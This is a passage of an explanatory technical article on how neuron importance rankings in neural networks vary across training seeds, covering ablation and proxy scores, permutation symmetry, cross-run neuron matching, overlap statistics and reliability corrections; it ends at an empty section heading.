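# Neuron importance rankings across random seeds: what one trained network shows about the model as a whole

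## What a neuron ranking is, and what changes when a network is retrained

A neuron ranking orders the neurons of a trained neural network by how much each one matters to what the network does. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks work inside, use rankings to choose which neurons to study. Engineers use them for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the parts that contribute little. A ranking usually describes the network from a single training run. A second run with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights produces a different network, and its ranking may not resemble the first.

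Suppose a researcher removes each neuron in turn from one trained image classifier, records how far accuracy falls, and reports that "the model" relies on the ten neurons whose removal hurt accuracy most. "The model" could mean this particular set of trained weights, in which case the claim may well be right, or it could mean the kind of network that this architecture and data produce, of which the researcher has tested only one example.

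The same step occurs in published work on much larger networks. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 released language models for neurons that the models cannot do without. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one's output changed when they added noise to the input, then masked neurons from the top of the list until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking five neurons raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text from about 11 to about 1.5 million. They concluded that LLMs in general contain very small sets of critical neurons. They checked that the same neurons rank highest with other input texts, but this check repeats the measurement without retraining the models, so the results for each model come from a single set of weights.

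### Neurons and importance scores

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function f to each resulting number separately. A common choice of f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron. The smallest useful example has one hidden layer:

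y = V f(Wx)

Here x is the input and y is the output. Row j of W, written wⱼ, determines what neuron j responds to, and the neuron's activation is aⱼ = f(wⱼ · x). Column j of V, written vⱼ, determines how that activation affects the output, so y is the sum of vⱼaⱼ over all hidden neurons.

The feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have this form with some added constants (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). The medium-sized GPT-2 model in that study has 98,304 such neurons. In a convolutional image network, the corresponding unit is a filter, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" differently, for a single entry of a weight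 matrix. Such an entry is one connection, much smaller than a row of W together with its column of V.

An importance score gives each neuron a number, and the ranking sorts by that number. Six families of score are common.

| Score | How to compute it for neuron j | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation loss | Set aⱼ to zero, change nothing else, and subtract the old loss from the new one | Causal |
| Gradient-based attribution | Multiply aⱼ by the derivative of the loss with respect to aⱼ | Approximation to a causal effect |
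| Weight size | Take the length of wⱼ, the length of vⱼ, or their product | Proxy |
| Activation variance | Take the variance of aⱼ over a data set | Proxy |
| Probe weight | Train a linear classifier to predict some property from the activations, and take the size of its weight on aⱼ | Proxy |
| Cross-network correlation | Find the highest correlation between aⱼ and any neuron of another trained network on the same inputs | Proxy |

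Ablation counts as causal because the researcher changes the network and observes the result. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses the term "causal effect" for the resulting change in loss and accuracy. The researcher still has to choose a replacement value for the neuron's activation. Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally active, so some researchers use the neuron's average activation instead. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, replacing it with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero changes what later layers receive. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tried both on small image classifiers, and in a few cases the networks performed slightly better with the average.

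A larger choice is whether to remove neurons one at a time or together. Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively, in ranked order, because networks have so many redundant neurons that removing one often has almost no effect. For example, Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and masked its three critical neurons one after another. After the first was masked, "Paris" was still the top answer, with a probability of 0.74. Its probability fell to 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third.

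Ablating every neuron of a large network separately takes a lot of compute, but gradients can be used to estimate the effects. The derivative of the loss with respect to aⱼ describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in aⱼ, so multiplying it by −aⱼ estimates how much the loss would change if aⱼ were set to zero. The estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly as aⱼ goes to zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) developed a related but more careful method called conductance, which first attributes a prediction to the input features and then measures how much of that attribution flows through a given hidden neuron.

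The remaining scores describe a neuron without disturbing it, and each can mislead in a different way. Weight size and activation variance can change even when the network's function does not. Because ReLU satisfies f(cz) = c f(z) for any positive c, one can multiply wⱼ by ten and divide vⱼ by ten without changing what the network computes. The neuron's incoming weights are then ten times larger and its activation variance is a hundred times larger, but its ablation loss is unchanged. The product of the lengths of wⱼ and vⱼ also stays the same, as do attribution and correlation. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which discourages extreme imbalances, but the example shows that weight size and activation variance are only loosely related to function. Chen and colleagues compared size with effect on accuracy for single weights. The top 10% by each measure overlapped by about 25%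 at most, where unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

Neurons can be ranked by activation variance because a neuron whose activation never changes cannot carry information about the input. But as Amjad and colleagues point out, a neuron's activation can vary a great deal in response to something irrelevant to the task, so they also scored neurons by how much information each one carries about the correct class. This score can miss neurons that are informative only in combination. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is on, either neuron alone may carry no information about the class, even though the pair determines it completely.

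Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied the last two scores in the table to translation and language models. For the probe, they trained a classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations, then ranked neurons by the classifier's weights. This ranking shows where the information is easy to read off, which may not be where the network uses it. For the correlation score, they trained three networks on different thirds of the data and ranked each neuron by its best match in another network, on the hypothesis that important neurons recur. A neuron ranks high on this score because it recurs, so finding that the top neurons recur would not be a new result.

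Researchers usually check a proxy for importance by ablating neurons according to its ranking. If the proxy is good, removing the top-ranked neurons should do more damage than removing the others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of check to class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to one class above the rest, and found that it predicted importance poorly. Amjad and colleagues reproduced that result when they ranked all the neurons of a network together, but when they ranked each layer separately in ReLU networks, selective neurons mattered more. Neurons in later layers were individually more selective and also more redundant, so pooling the layers hid the relation or even reversed it. Whole-network and within-layer rankings can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same network.

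### The trained instance and the training recipe

"The model" in the classifier example can mean either a trained instance or a training recipe. A trained instance is one set of weights, produced by one training run. A training recipe is the architecture, the data and the training procedure, without the random choices of any particular run. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between an "artifact" and a "procedure". Most published results about BERT, a widely used language model, rested on a few released checkpoints, so nobody could tell how much of a finding came from BERT's design and how much from chance in one run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 more instances to find out.

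If "the model" means one trained instance, testing whether a ranking describes it requires enough data and a sound ablation procedure, but no second training run. This meaning is often the one that matters in practice. Everyone who downloads Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs the same weights, so an attacker who knows which five neurons to disable in one copy knows it for every copy.

A question about a training recipe concerns the population of networks it can produce, and one run is a sample of size one. Sellam and colleagues summarise a recipe by the average of a performance measure over seeds, which they estimate from several runs. They note that a single trained network gives no way to estimate the variance due to the pretraining seed. Their method applies easily to accuracy, since every run has one, but averaging "the importance of neuron 12" over 25 runs first requires deciding which neuron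 in each run counts as neuron 12.

The training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If the recipe uses dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the seed also determines which neurons are switched off at each step. It does not change the architecture, data set, loss function, optimiser, learning rate or length of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, keeping the original hyperparameters, code and data and varying only the seeds. The seeds changed more than the order of the data, because the code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run trained on sequences that no other run had seen in quite that form.

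Some comparisons between training runs change more than the seed. Dalvi and colleagues changed the training data along with the initial weights. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the seed of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, from the seed of fine-tuning, the short later stage that adapts the network to a task. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they assumed this was the smallest possible change between two models, so the similarity they found would be a rough upper limit on what to expect from larger changes. If a neuron ranking changes greatly under a new seed, it would be surprising for it to stay the same under a new architecture.

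Equal accuracy across networks does not show which neurons each one uses. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden neurons, that all reached 100% accuracy at tracking whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Finding which neurons carried the answer still required swapping the activations of chosen sets of neurons in each network.

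### Why "neuron 12" means nothing across independent runs

The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and the one-hidden-layer network is enough to prove it. Let P be a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector. Reorder the rows of W to get PW, and reorder the columns of V in the same way to get VPᵀ. The new network computes

VPᵀ f(PWx) = VPᵀP f(Wx) = V f(Wx) = y

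The first equality holds because f acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before applying f gives the same result as reordering them afterward. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes the reordering by P, so PᵀP is the identity. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation in this form. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a shorter version that includes the constants. The output is a sum with one term per neuron, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

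A layer of 100 neurons, the width Amjad and colleagues used for handwritten digits, has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings that all give the same function, a property called permutation symmetry. Each neuron keeps its ablation score when the layer is reordered, so only the labels attached to the scores change. If neuron 12 has the largest score and moves to position 57, neuron 57 then has the largest score.

Standard training code draws the starting weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, and gradient descent treats all positions alike, so an important detector is exactly as likely to end up at position 12 as at position 57. Someone who compares the top ten neurons of two independent runs by number, in a layer of 100, should expect one number in common on average, the same as for two random lists. They should expect the same overlap even if the second network were a perfect copy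 of the first with its neurons randomly shuffled. A low overlap by number is therefore no evidence that importance is unstable. A real comparison has to pair up neurons by what they do, for example by the correlation of their activations.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses permutation symmetry to merge two networks. It reorders the neurons of one network to line up with those of the other, which leaves the first network's function unchanged, and then merges the two sets of weights. However, two independent runs are not necessarily shuffled copies of each other. Permutation symmetry guarantees only that the neuron labels are meaningless, so whether the neurons in the two runs correspond has to be tested empirically.

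The symmetry also has limits. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, so the layers they join must be reordered in the same way. Lim and colleagues broke the symmetry deliberately by freezing some weights at fixed random values, in a different pattern for each neuron, which makes each position distinct. Neuron 12 in one such network could in principle correspond to neuron 12 in another with the same frozen weights. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) covers a range of similar modifications, but ordinary fully connected layers have none of them.

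Runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint, by contrast, begin with identical weights in identical order, so neuron 12 has the same role in every run when fine-tuning begins. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps and has no operation that swaps two neurons. Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate should therefore leave most of the numbering usable, so comparing neurons by number makes sense at least as a first attempt. This argument rests on how training works, and it gets weaker as fine-tuning gets longer, because a neuron can drift into a new role while keeping its position. Independent runs that share their initial weights and differ only in data order also begin with a common numbering, but their neurons have no learned roles yet.

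### Why neurons and not arbitrary directions

If the labels are arbitrary, the neurons may be too. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described along any set of axes, so we need a reason to rank neurons rather than directions along other axes.

If we replace P with a general invertible matrix A, the step of the derivation that moved P past f requires f(Az) = A f(z), which is false for most A. For example, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.7, 0.7). Rotating first gives roughly (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so a rotated layer is not equivalent to the original. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices can pass through various functions f. For ReLU, only reorderings combined with positive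 rescalings can. For a layer with no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix can, so the neuron axes there are arbitrary.

They also tested the difference on a small convolutional network trained to classify images. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs to see how much accuracy returned. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation did, because the later layers could adapt to reordered neurons but not fully to the mixing of neurons that a rotation causes.

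*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way, and reserves "neuron" for directions in such a basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives experimental evidence that the choice of f makes those directions special. A privileged basis encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons, but many features still end up spread over several. Independent runs also don't necessarily use their neurons in the same way. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that runs with different seeds align better along neuron axes than along rotated ones, while *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds no single basis on which runs converge.

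### What could be stable

With the labels gone, a ranking could still carry over to a retrained network in several ways, and they can come apart.

The most demanding claim is that a particular neuron's role recurs, meaning that the second run contains a neuron active on the same inputs. Even then, its rank may not recur. Suppose one neuron detects commas in the first run and two neurons both do so in the second. The role has survived, but removing either copy alone may have almost no effect on the second network, so a neuron near the top of the first ranking may have two counterparts near the bottom of the second.

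The importance distribution could have the same shape after retraining even if no individual neuron has a counterpart. For example, a training recipe might produce a few indispensable neurons in every run, but with different functions each time. One way to compare the distributions is to sort each network's scores from largest to smallest, ignoring which neuron each score belongs to, and compare the resulting curves. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a typical curve for image classifiers, in which most neurons have little effect on accuracy when removed.

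A neuron's layer is another property that may carry over between runs. The architecture fixes the order of the layers, so the third layer of one run corresponds to the third layer of another without matching individual neurons. This let Amjad and colleagues average over 50 separately initialised networks for each of their two smaller data sets and report that ablation does less harm in deeper layers.

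Finally, the rule that predicts importance could hold in every run. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) proposes that removing a neuron lowers accuracy more if the distribution of its incoming weights has changed more since the start of training. Such a rule relates two quantities inside one network, so a researcher can test it in each run without matching neurons across runs. It may still hold only for networks built and trained in a particular way. For example, the relation that Amjad and colleagues found within layers between class information and importance was clear with the ReLU activation function but weak with the sigmoid.

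Qin and colleagues' finding that five particular neurons are critical in Llama-3-8B-Instruct applies to one trained network. They also claim more broadly that critical sets are tiny and tend to sit in the outer layers. Their 21 models are real evidence for these broader claims, because the pattern recurs across changes much larger than a new seed. But the evidence is weaker than 21 separately pretrained models would provide, because several are further-trained versions of Llama or Qwen and so share their pretraining with related models. The size of the critical set also varied a good deal, from three neurons in Gemma-7B to 28 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Without repeated runs of any one recipe, we can't tell how much of that spread a new seed alone would produce.

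## How to measure the variation between rankings

To separate the effect of the seed from everything else, a researcher trains one recipe several times and compares the resulting rankings. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Train several networks from the same recipe with different training seeds.
2. Score every neuron in each network with the same importance score, once on each of two separate sets of inputs.
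3. Match neurons between networks by how they respond to the same inputs.
4. Compare the ranks of the matched neurons.
5. Set the result against a baseline (the agreement that chance would produce) and a ceiling (the agreement that noisy scores would allow even if retraining changed nothing).

### A five-neuron example

Suppose networks A and B come from the same recipe, and each has five hidden neurons. Ablating the neurons one at a time raises the loss by these amounts:

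| Neuron number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Network B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Spearman's rho measures how well two rankings of the same n items agree. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the example, A's neurons rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and B's rank 4, 5, 1, 3, 2. The differences are −3, −3, 2, 1 and 3, the squared differences sum to 32, and ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. When neurons are matched by number, the two rankings look closer to reversed than to identical.

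Now suppose the activations show that a1 behaves like b3, a2 like b5, a3 like b4, a4 like b1 and a5 like b2. The losses of the matched neurons are 9 and 8, 7 and 6, 4 and 4, 2 and 2, and 1 and 1. Each neuron has the same rank as its partner, so ρ is 1, and the −0.6 came entirely from the arbitrary numbering of the neurons.

Kendall's tau is an alternative to rho. It is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. When neurons are compared by number, A and B agree on three of the ten pairs and disagree on seven, so tau is −0.4. After matching, it is 1. Tau is easy to interpret. For example, a value of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on the order of 80% of pairs.

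### Matching neurons by their activations

To match neurons, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record each neuron's activations. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu et al., 2018) describes a neuron by this list of activations because it shows how the neuron responds to the input. Weights are much harder to compare beyond the first layer, because each one is tied to a neuron in the layer below, and the order of those neurons is also arbitrary due to permutation symmetry.

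In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different initialisations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each layer, they computed the correlation between every neuron of one network and every neuron of another. For the first layer, which has 96 filters, this gave a 96 by 96 table. They chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. When they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relations, seven of the eight best-matched filters in the first layer stayed the same.

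The simplest way to use such a table is to match each neuron in A to the neuron in B with which it correlates best. This gives every neuron in A a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. In the first layer, Li and colleagues found best correlations ranging from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.3. If the activations of 2,000 neurons were pure noise, the best of the 2,000 correlations would average about 0.34 over 100 inputs and 0.11 over 1,000. Using more inputs reduces these chance correlations, but two neurons can also correlate moderately because both respond to something as crude as a bright image.

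Best correlation can also give several neurons of A the same partner. If five of A's top ten neurons share one partner in B's top ten, one important neuron in B counts as five agreements. Searching from B to A instead may give a different result. The measure also tends to make a wide layer look similar to any other layer. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an extreme example with two small networks, whose neurons are uncorrelated with each other, and a third network, twice as wide, that contains copies of both sets. The average best correlation is 0 between the small networks but 1 from either of them to the wide one.

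One-to-one assignment prevents this sharing by using each neuron exactly once. It chooses the pairing with the largest total correlation. *REPAIR* (2022) identifies this as a linear sum assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The algorithm first converts the correlations so that a high correlation becomes a low number. It then adds or subtracts constants across whole rows and columns, which changes the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the same. When no entry is negative and the table contains n zeros with no two in the same row or column, those zeros mark the best assignment.

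The time needed to match n neurons grows roughly with n³, according to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026). For one layer of the medium-sized GPT-2, with 4,096 neurons, n³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰, which is feasible. For all 98,304 neurons at once it is about 10¹⁵, which is a practical reason to match layer by layer.

Assignment has the opposite fault to best correlation, because it must pair every neuron, even when no good match is available. Li and colleagues suggest a case in which one network uses six filters for human faces and another uses five. Five of the six have good matches, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter, whose rank adds noise to the comparison. Assignment can also break up a good match to increase the total correlation. Suppose a1 correlates 0.9 with b1 and 0.8 with b2, while a2 correlates 0.8 with b1 and 0.1 with b2. The highest total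 comes from pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, although a1 and b1 are each other's closest match.

A better rule for comparing rankings lets neurons stay unmatched. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. In the faces example, the sixth filter would then normally have no partner. A researcher can also require a minimum correlation, or add dummy neurons to the assignment problem. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes using dummies with very high penalties to handle layers of different sizes. If the penalties are moderate instead, a neuron can be matched to a dummy whenever every real match would be worse.

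When a neuron in one network has no single counterpart in another, a group of neurons may still match a group in the other network. Wang and colleagues match two groups if a weighted sum of either group's activations can reproduce each neuron in the other to within a set error. Comparing the importance of groups requires ablating each group as a whole, because the scores of its individual neurons do not add up to the group's score.

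Any matching rule needs its own baseline. Dravid and colleagues applied their procedure to untrained networks and found very few matches. They also tested trained networks with deliberately misaligned inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared against a randomly rotated layer. The choice of threshold also matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of rarely active features. It plots the share of matched features against the threshold for a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, a large share of features match in the trained network and very few in the random one, so the difference between the two does not depend on one convenient threshold.

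### Two ways to inflate the agreement

The matching must not use the importance scores. Sorting each network's neurons by ablation loss and pairing them by rank gives a rho of 1 for any two networks, even if they have nothing in common.

A less obvious version of this mistake is to match neurons using a similarity measure that depends on scale. Matching raw activations by squared distance, for example, tends to pair neurons that have large activations with each other. A ranking by activation variance would then agree across the two networks partly because of how the neurons were matched. Correlation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scale.

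Dropping unmatched neurons also inflates the agreement. Suppose 30 of A's top 50 neurons have a partner in B, and 24 of those partners are in B's top 50. The overlap is 80% of the matched neurons (24 out of 30) but only 48% of A's top 50 (24 out of 50). The other 20 neurons are important in A and have no counterpart in B, so dropping them hides clear instability in the ranking. A stricter matching threshold makes this worse, because it removes doubtful matches and can raise the agreement among those that remain. A study should therefore report the share of neurons it matched, both overall and among the top k, and count an unmatched top neuron as a disagreement.

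### Top-k overlap and chance

Top-k overlap is the share of A's k highest-ranked neurons whose partners are among B's k highest-ranked. It fits most claims about important neurons better than rho does, because rho gives as much weight to the order of the unimportant neurons as to the order of the important ones. The two measures can disagree completely:

| Change between two rankings of 2,000 neurons | Top-50 overlap | Spearman's rho |
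|---|---|---|
| The top 50 keep their ranks and the other 1,950 shuffle at random | 100% | about 0.07 |
| The top 50 swap places with the next 50 | 0% | 0.9998 |

Many neurons have almost no effect when removed one at a time, so their order is mostly noise. This makes the problem in the first row the more realistic one. The second row shows why overlap should be measured at more than one value of k. The neurons just below a cut-off may be almost as important as those just above it.

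If the two rankings are unrelated, a neuron's partner has a probability of k/N of being in the other top k, where N is the number of neurons. For the top 50 of 2,000, the expected overlap by chance is 2.5%, or 1.25 neurons. Five or more shared neurons would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of cases. An overlap of five is therefore good evidence that the rankings are related, but 45 of the 50 neurons differ, so a test against chance cannot establish that a ranking is stable.

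The baseline k/N is too low when the ranking covers several layers. Suppose a network has ten layers of 200 neurons each, and all the important neurons are in the first layer in every run. Even if two runs chose their top 50 at random within that layer, their expected overlap would be 50/200, or 25%, while k/N is only 2.5%. To test whether the runs agree on individual neurons more than their layers alone would explain, one can repeatedly shuffle the pairing of neurons between runs within each layer and compare the observed overlap with the shuffled ones.

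Some papers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons two lists share by the number of distinct neurons in the two lists combined. If two lists of 50 neurons share 25, the overlap is 50% but the Jaccard index is 25/75, or 33%. Comparing an overlap with a Jaccard index requires converting one to the other first.

### The ceiling set by noisy scores

Even a perfectly stable ranking would look unstable if the scores were noisy. Psychologists have the same problem when they rank people by test performance. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) defines reliability in this setting as the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently. Leaving aside systematic changes between sessions, reliability is the variance of the true differences divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If true ablation losses have a variance of 4 across neurons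 and the error variance is 1, the reliability is 0.8. If the true variance is only 1, the same error variance gives a reliability of 0.5. A layer whose neurons all matter about equally will therefore have an unreliable ranking even if each measurement is fairly precise.

The reliabilities of two sets of scores limit how well the sets can agree. A formula that goes back to Charles Spearman gives

observed agreement ≈ true agreement × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

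If the true agreement between two seeds' rankings is 0.7 and each ranking has a reliability of 0.8, the observed agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A researcher who attributes all the disagreement to retraining mistakes some measurement error for an effect of the seed. Dividing 0.56 by 0.8 corrects for this error and gives 0.7.

One can estimate the reliability of a network's neuron importance scores by splitting the inputs into halves, scoring every neuron on each half, and calculating the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Scores from the full data are more reliable than scores from half of it, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates their reliability as 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.67, the reliability of the full scores is about 0.80.

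The correction assumes that the errors in the two networks are unrelated. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains, in a derivation for measurements of gene products in yeast, that unrelated errors cancel in the covariance between two variables but still inflate the variance of each. Scoring both networks on the same inputs can violate the assumption, because an unusual batch of images may make the same kind of neuron look important in both. Comparing A's scores on the first half of the inputs with B's scores on the second half avoids this shared error, but the correction should then use the reliability of scores from half the data.

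The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise. In one example, a true correlation of 0.78 showed up as 0.33. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Adding test questions per person reduced the bias, but adding people only made the biased estimate more precise. In a neuron ranking, inputs correspond to questions and neurons to people. A very wide layer can therefore give a precise value of rho that is far too low, and scoring each neuron on more inputs reduces this bias.

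The formula strictly applies to correlations between scores, so it is only an approximation for rho. Top-k overlap has no equally simple correction, but one can compare the overlap between two rankings of the same network with the overlap between networks. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend a similar check for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a given behaviour. They resample the data with replacement, repeat the analysis at least 100 times, and tentatively propose a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. For lists of equal length, that corresponds to an overlap of about 89%. This threshold is for repeated measurements of one network, so it does not indicate how much overlap to expect after retraining.

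### Separating initialisation from data order

Researchers can test whether initialisation or data order matters more by varying one and holding the other fixed, but the results are easy to misread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in final loss for language models with 300 million parameters, with five models in each condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both sources varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources acted separately, their variances (the squared standard deviations) would add up to the variance of the combined condition, but their sum is 63% larger. Five models give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but larger experiments show the same pattern.

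In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied image generators using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score of image quality. They varied initialisation, data order and the random noise added during training, one at a time. Combining the three separate spreads predicts a standard deviation of 0.50, while varying everything at once gave 0.44. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a more extreme case, in which varying any one source alone produced the full variance in an image classifier's accuracy.

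An interaction between initialisation and data order would explain these results. The effect of an initialisation may depend on the data order that follows it, so the spread has a part due to each source and a part due to their interaction. Varying only one source captures that source's part plus the interaction, so adding the results for the two sources counts the interaction twice.

A crossed design separates the effects of initialisation and data order by training every initialisation with every data order. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT on three tasks, using 25 initialisations and 25 data orders, or 625 runs, per task. The initialisations differed only in the new final layer, and the outcome was the task score. They concluded that the two sources contribute about equally to the variation, but holding either one fixed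 reduced it only slightly. On a paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation was 0.061 across all runs and averaged 0.058 or 0.059 among runs that shared one of the two seeds. Most of the variation must therefore have come from particular combinations of seeds or from other noise in the runs, and these two sources cannot be separated with only one run per combination.

This only works if the code treats the two seeds separately. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but wasn't passed to the function that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group trained on the same examples in the same order, so the paper presents its standard deviations as lower bounds on the full variation.

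For a ranking, the outcome is a whole list of scores, so the calculation needs some adapting. Suppose every neuron has a counterpart in every run, and standardise the scores within each run. One can then write the score of neuron n, with initialisation i and data order j, as

s = uₙ + aₙᵢ + bₙⱼ + cₙᵢⱼ + e

Here uₙ is the part of the neuron's importance that is the same in every run, aₙᵢ depends on the initialisation, bₙⱼ depends on the data order, cₙᵢⱼ is their interaction, and e is measurement error. If these parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two sets of scores equals the variance of the parts they have in common. The correlations in this table are invented:

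| Two sets of scores from | Parts in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One network, scored on separate inputs | u, a, b, c | 0.80 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | u, a | 0.55 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | u, b | 0.45 |
| Different initialisation and data order | u | 0.40 |

Subtraction gives each part's share of the variance. The stable part is 0.40, initialisation accounts for 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, and data order for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. Their interaction accounts for 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.20, and measurement error for 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Correcting for a reliability of 0.80 raises the agreement between fully independent runs from 0.40 to 0.50.

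The interaction term also includes the small numerical differences that arise when several processors add numbers in varying order. Retraining with every seed fixed shows how much these differences matter. Dufour and colleagues did this 24 times. The weights usually differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the image score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 with different seeds. A neuron ranking might be more sensitive than an image score, so the check is worth repeating for rankings.

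The model's assumption that every neuron has a counterpart in every run is harder to satisfy. Matching each pair of runs separately can give contradictory results. For example, neuron a1 in run A may match b3 in run B, and b3 may match c2 in run C, while a1's best match in run C is c5. One solution is to match every run to a single reference run and repeat the analysis with a different reference. Runs with the same initialisation may also be easier to match, which would make initialisation look more important than it is.

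### Why pairs of runs are not independent

Five runs give ten pairs of rankings, and 20 runs give 190. Each run appears in 19 of those 190 pairs, so the pairs are not separate measurements. If one run produces an unusual ranking, it lowers the agreement in all 19 of its pairs.

As a small example, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares five sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds. It matches the features of each pair of autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, then scores the pair by the average cosine similarity of the matched features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The ten scores average 0.886. The four that involve seed 1 average 0.854 and the other six average 0.907, so much of the spread comes from one run.

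If the ten pairwise values were independent, the standard error of their average would be about 0.013. A jackknife, which leaves out one run at a time and recomputes the average from the remaining pairs, gives about 0.025, nearly twice as large.

The bootstrap draws runs at random with replacement, recomputes the average agreement over pairs of distinct runs, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the average. Two copies of the same run must not count as a pair, because they agree perfectly. Drawing neurons instead of runs would only show how precise the measurement is for these particular networks. In a crossed design, runs that share an initialisation or a data order are related, so the bootstrap has to draw initialisations and data orders separately and keep all the runs that belong to each.

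## How much a ranking varies before anything is retrained

A ranking can change while the network stays the same, because different inputs, scores or settings give a different order. Rankings of two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree better than two rankings of one network. Some studies of this variation report results over several "seeds", but those seeds affect only the choice of inputs or steps of the analysis. None of the studies below retrains a network.

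### Other inputs

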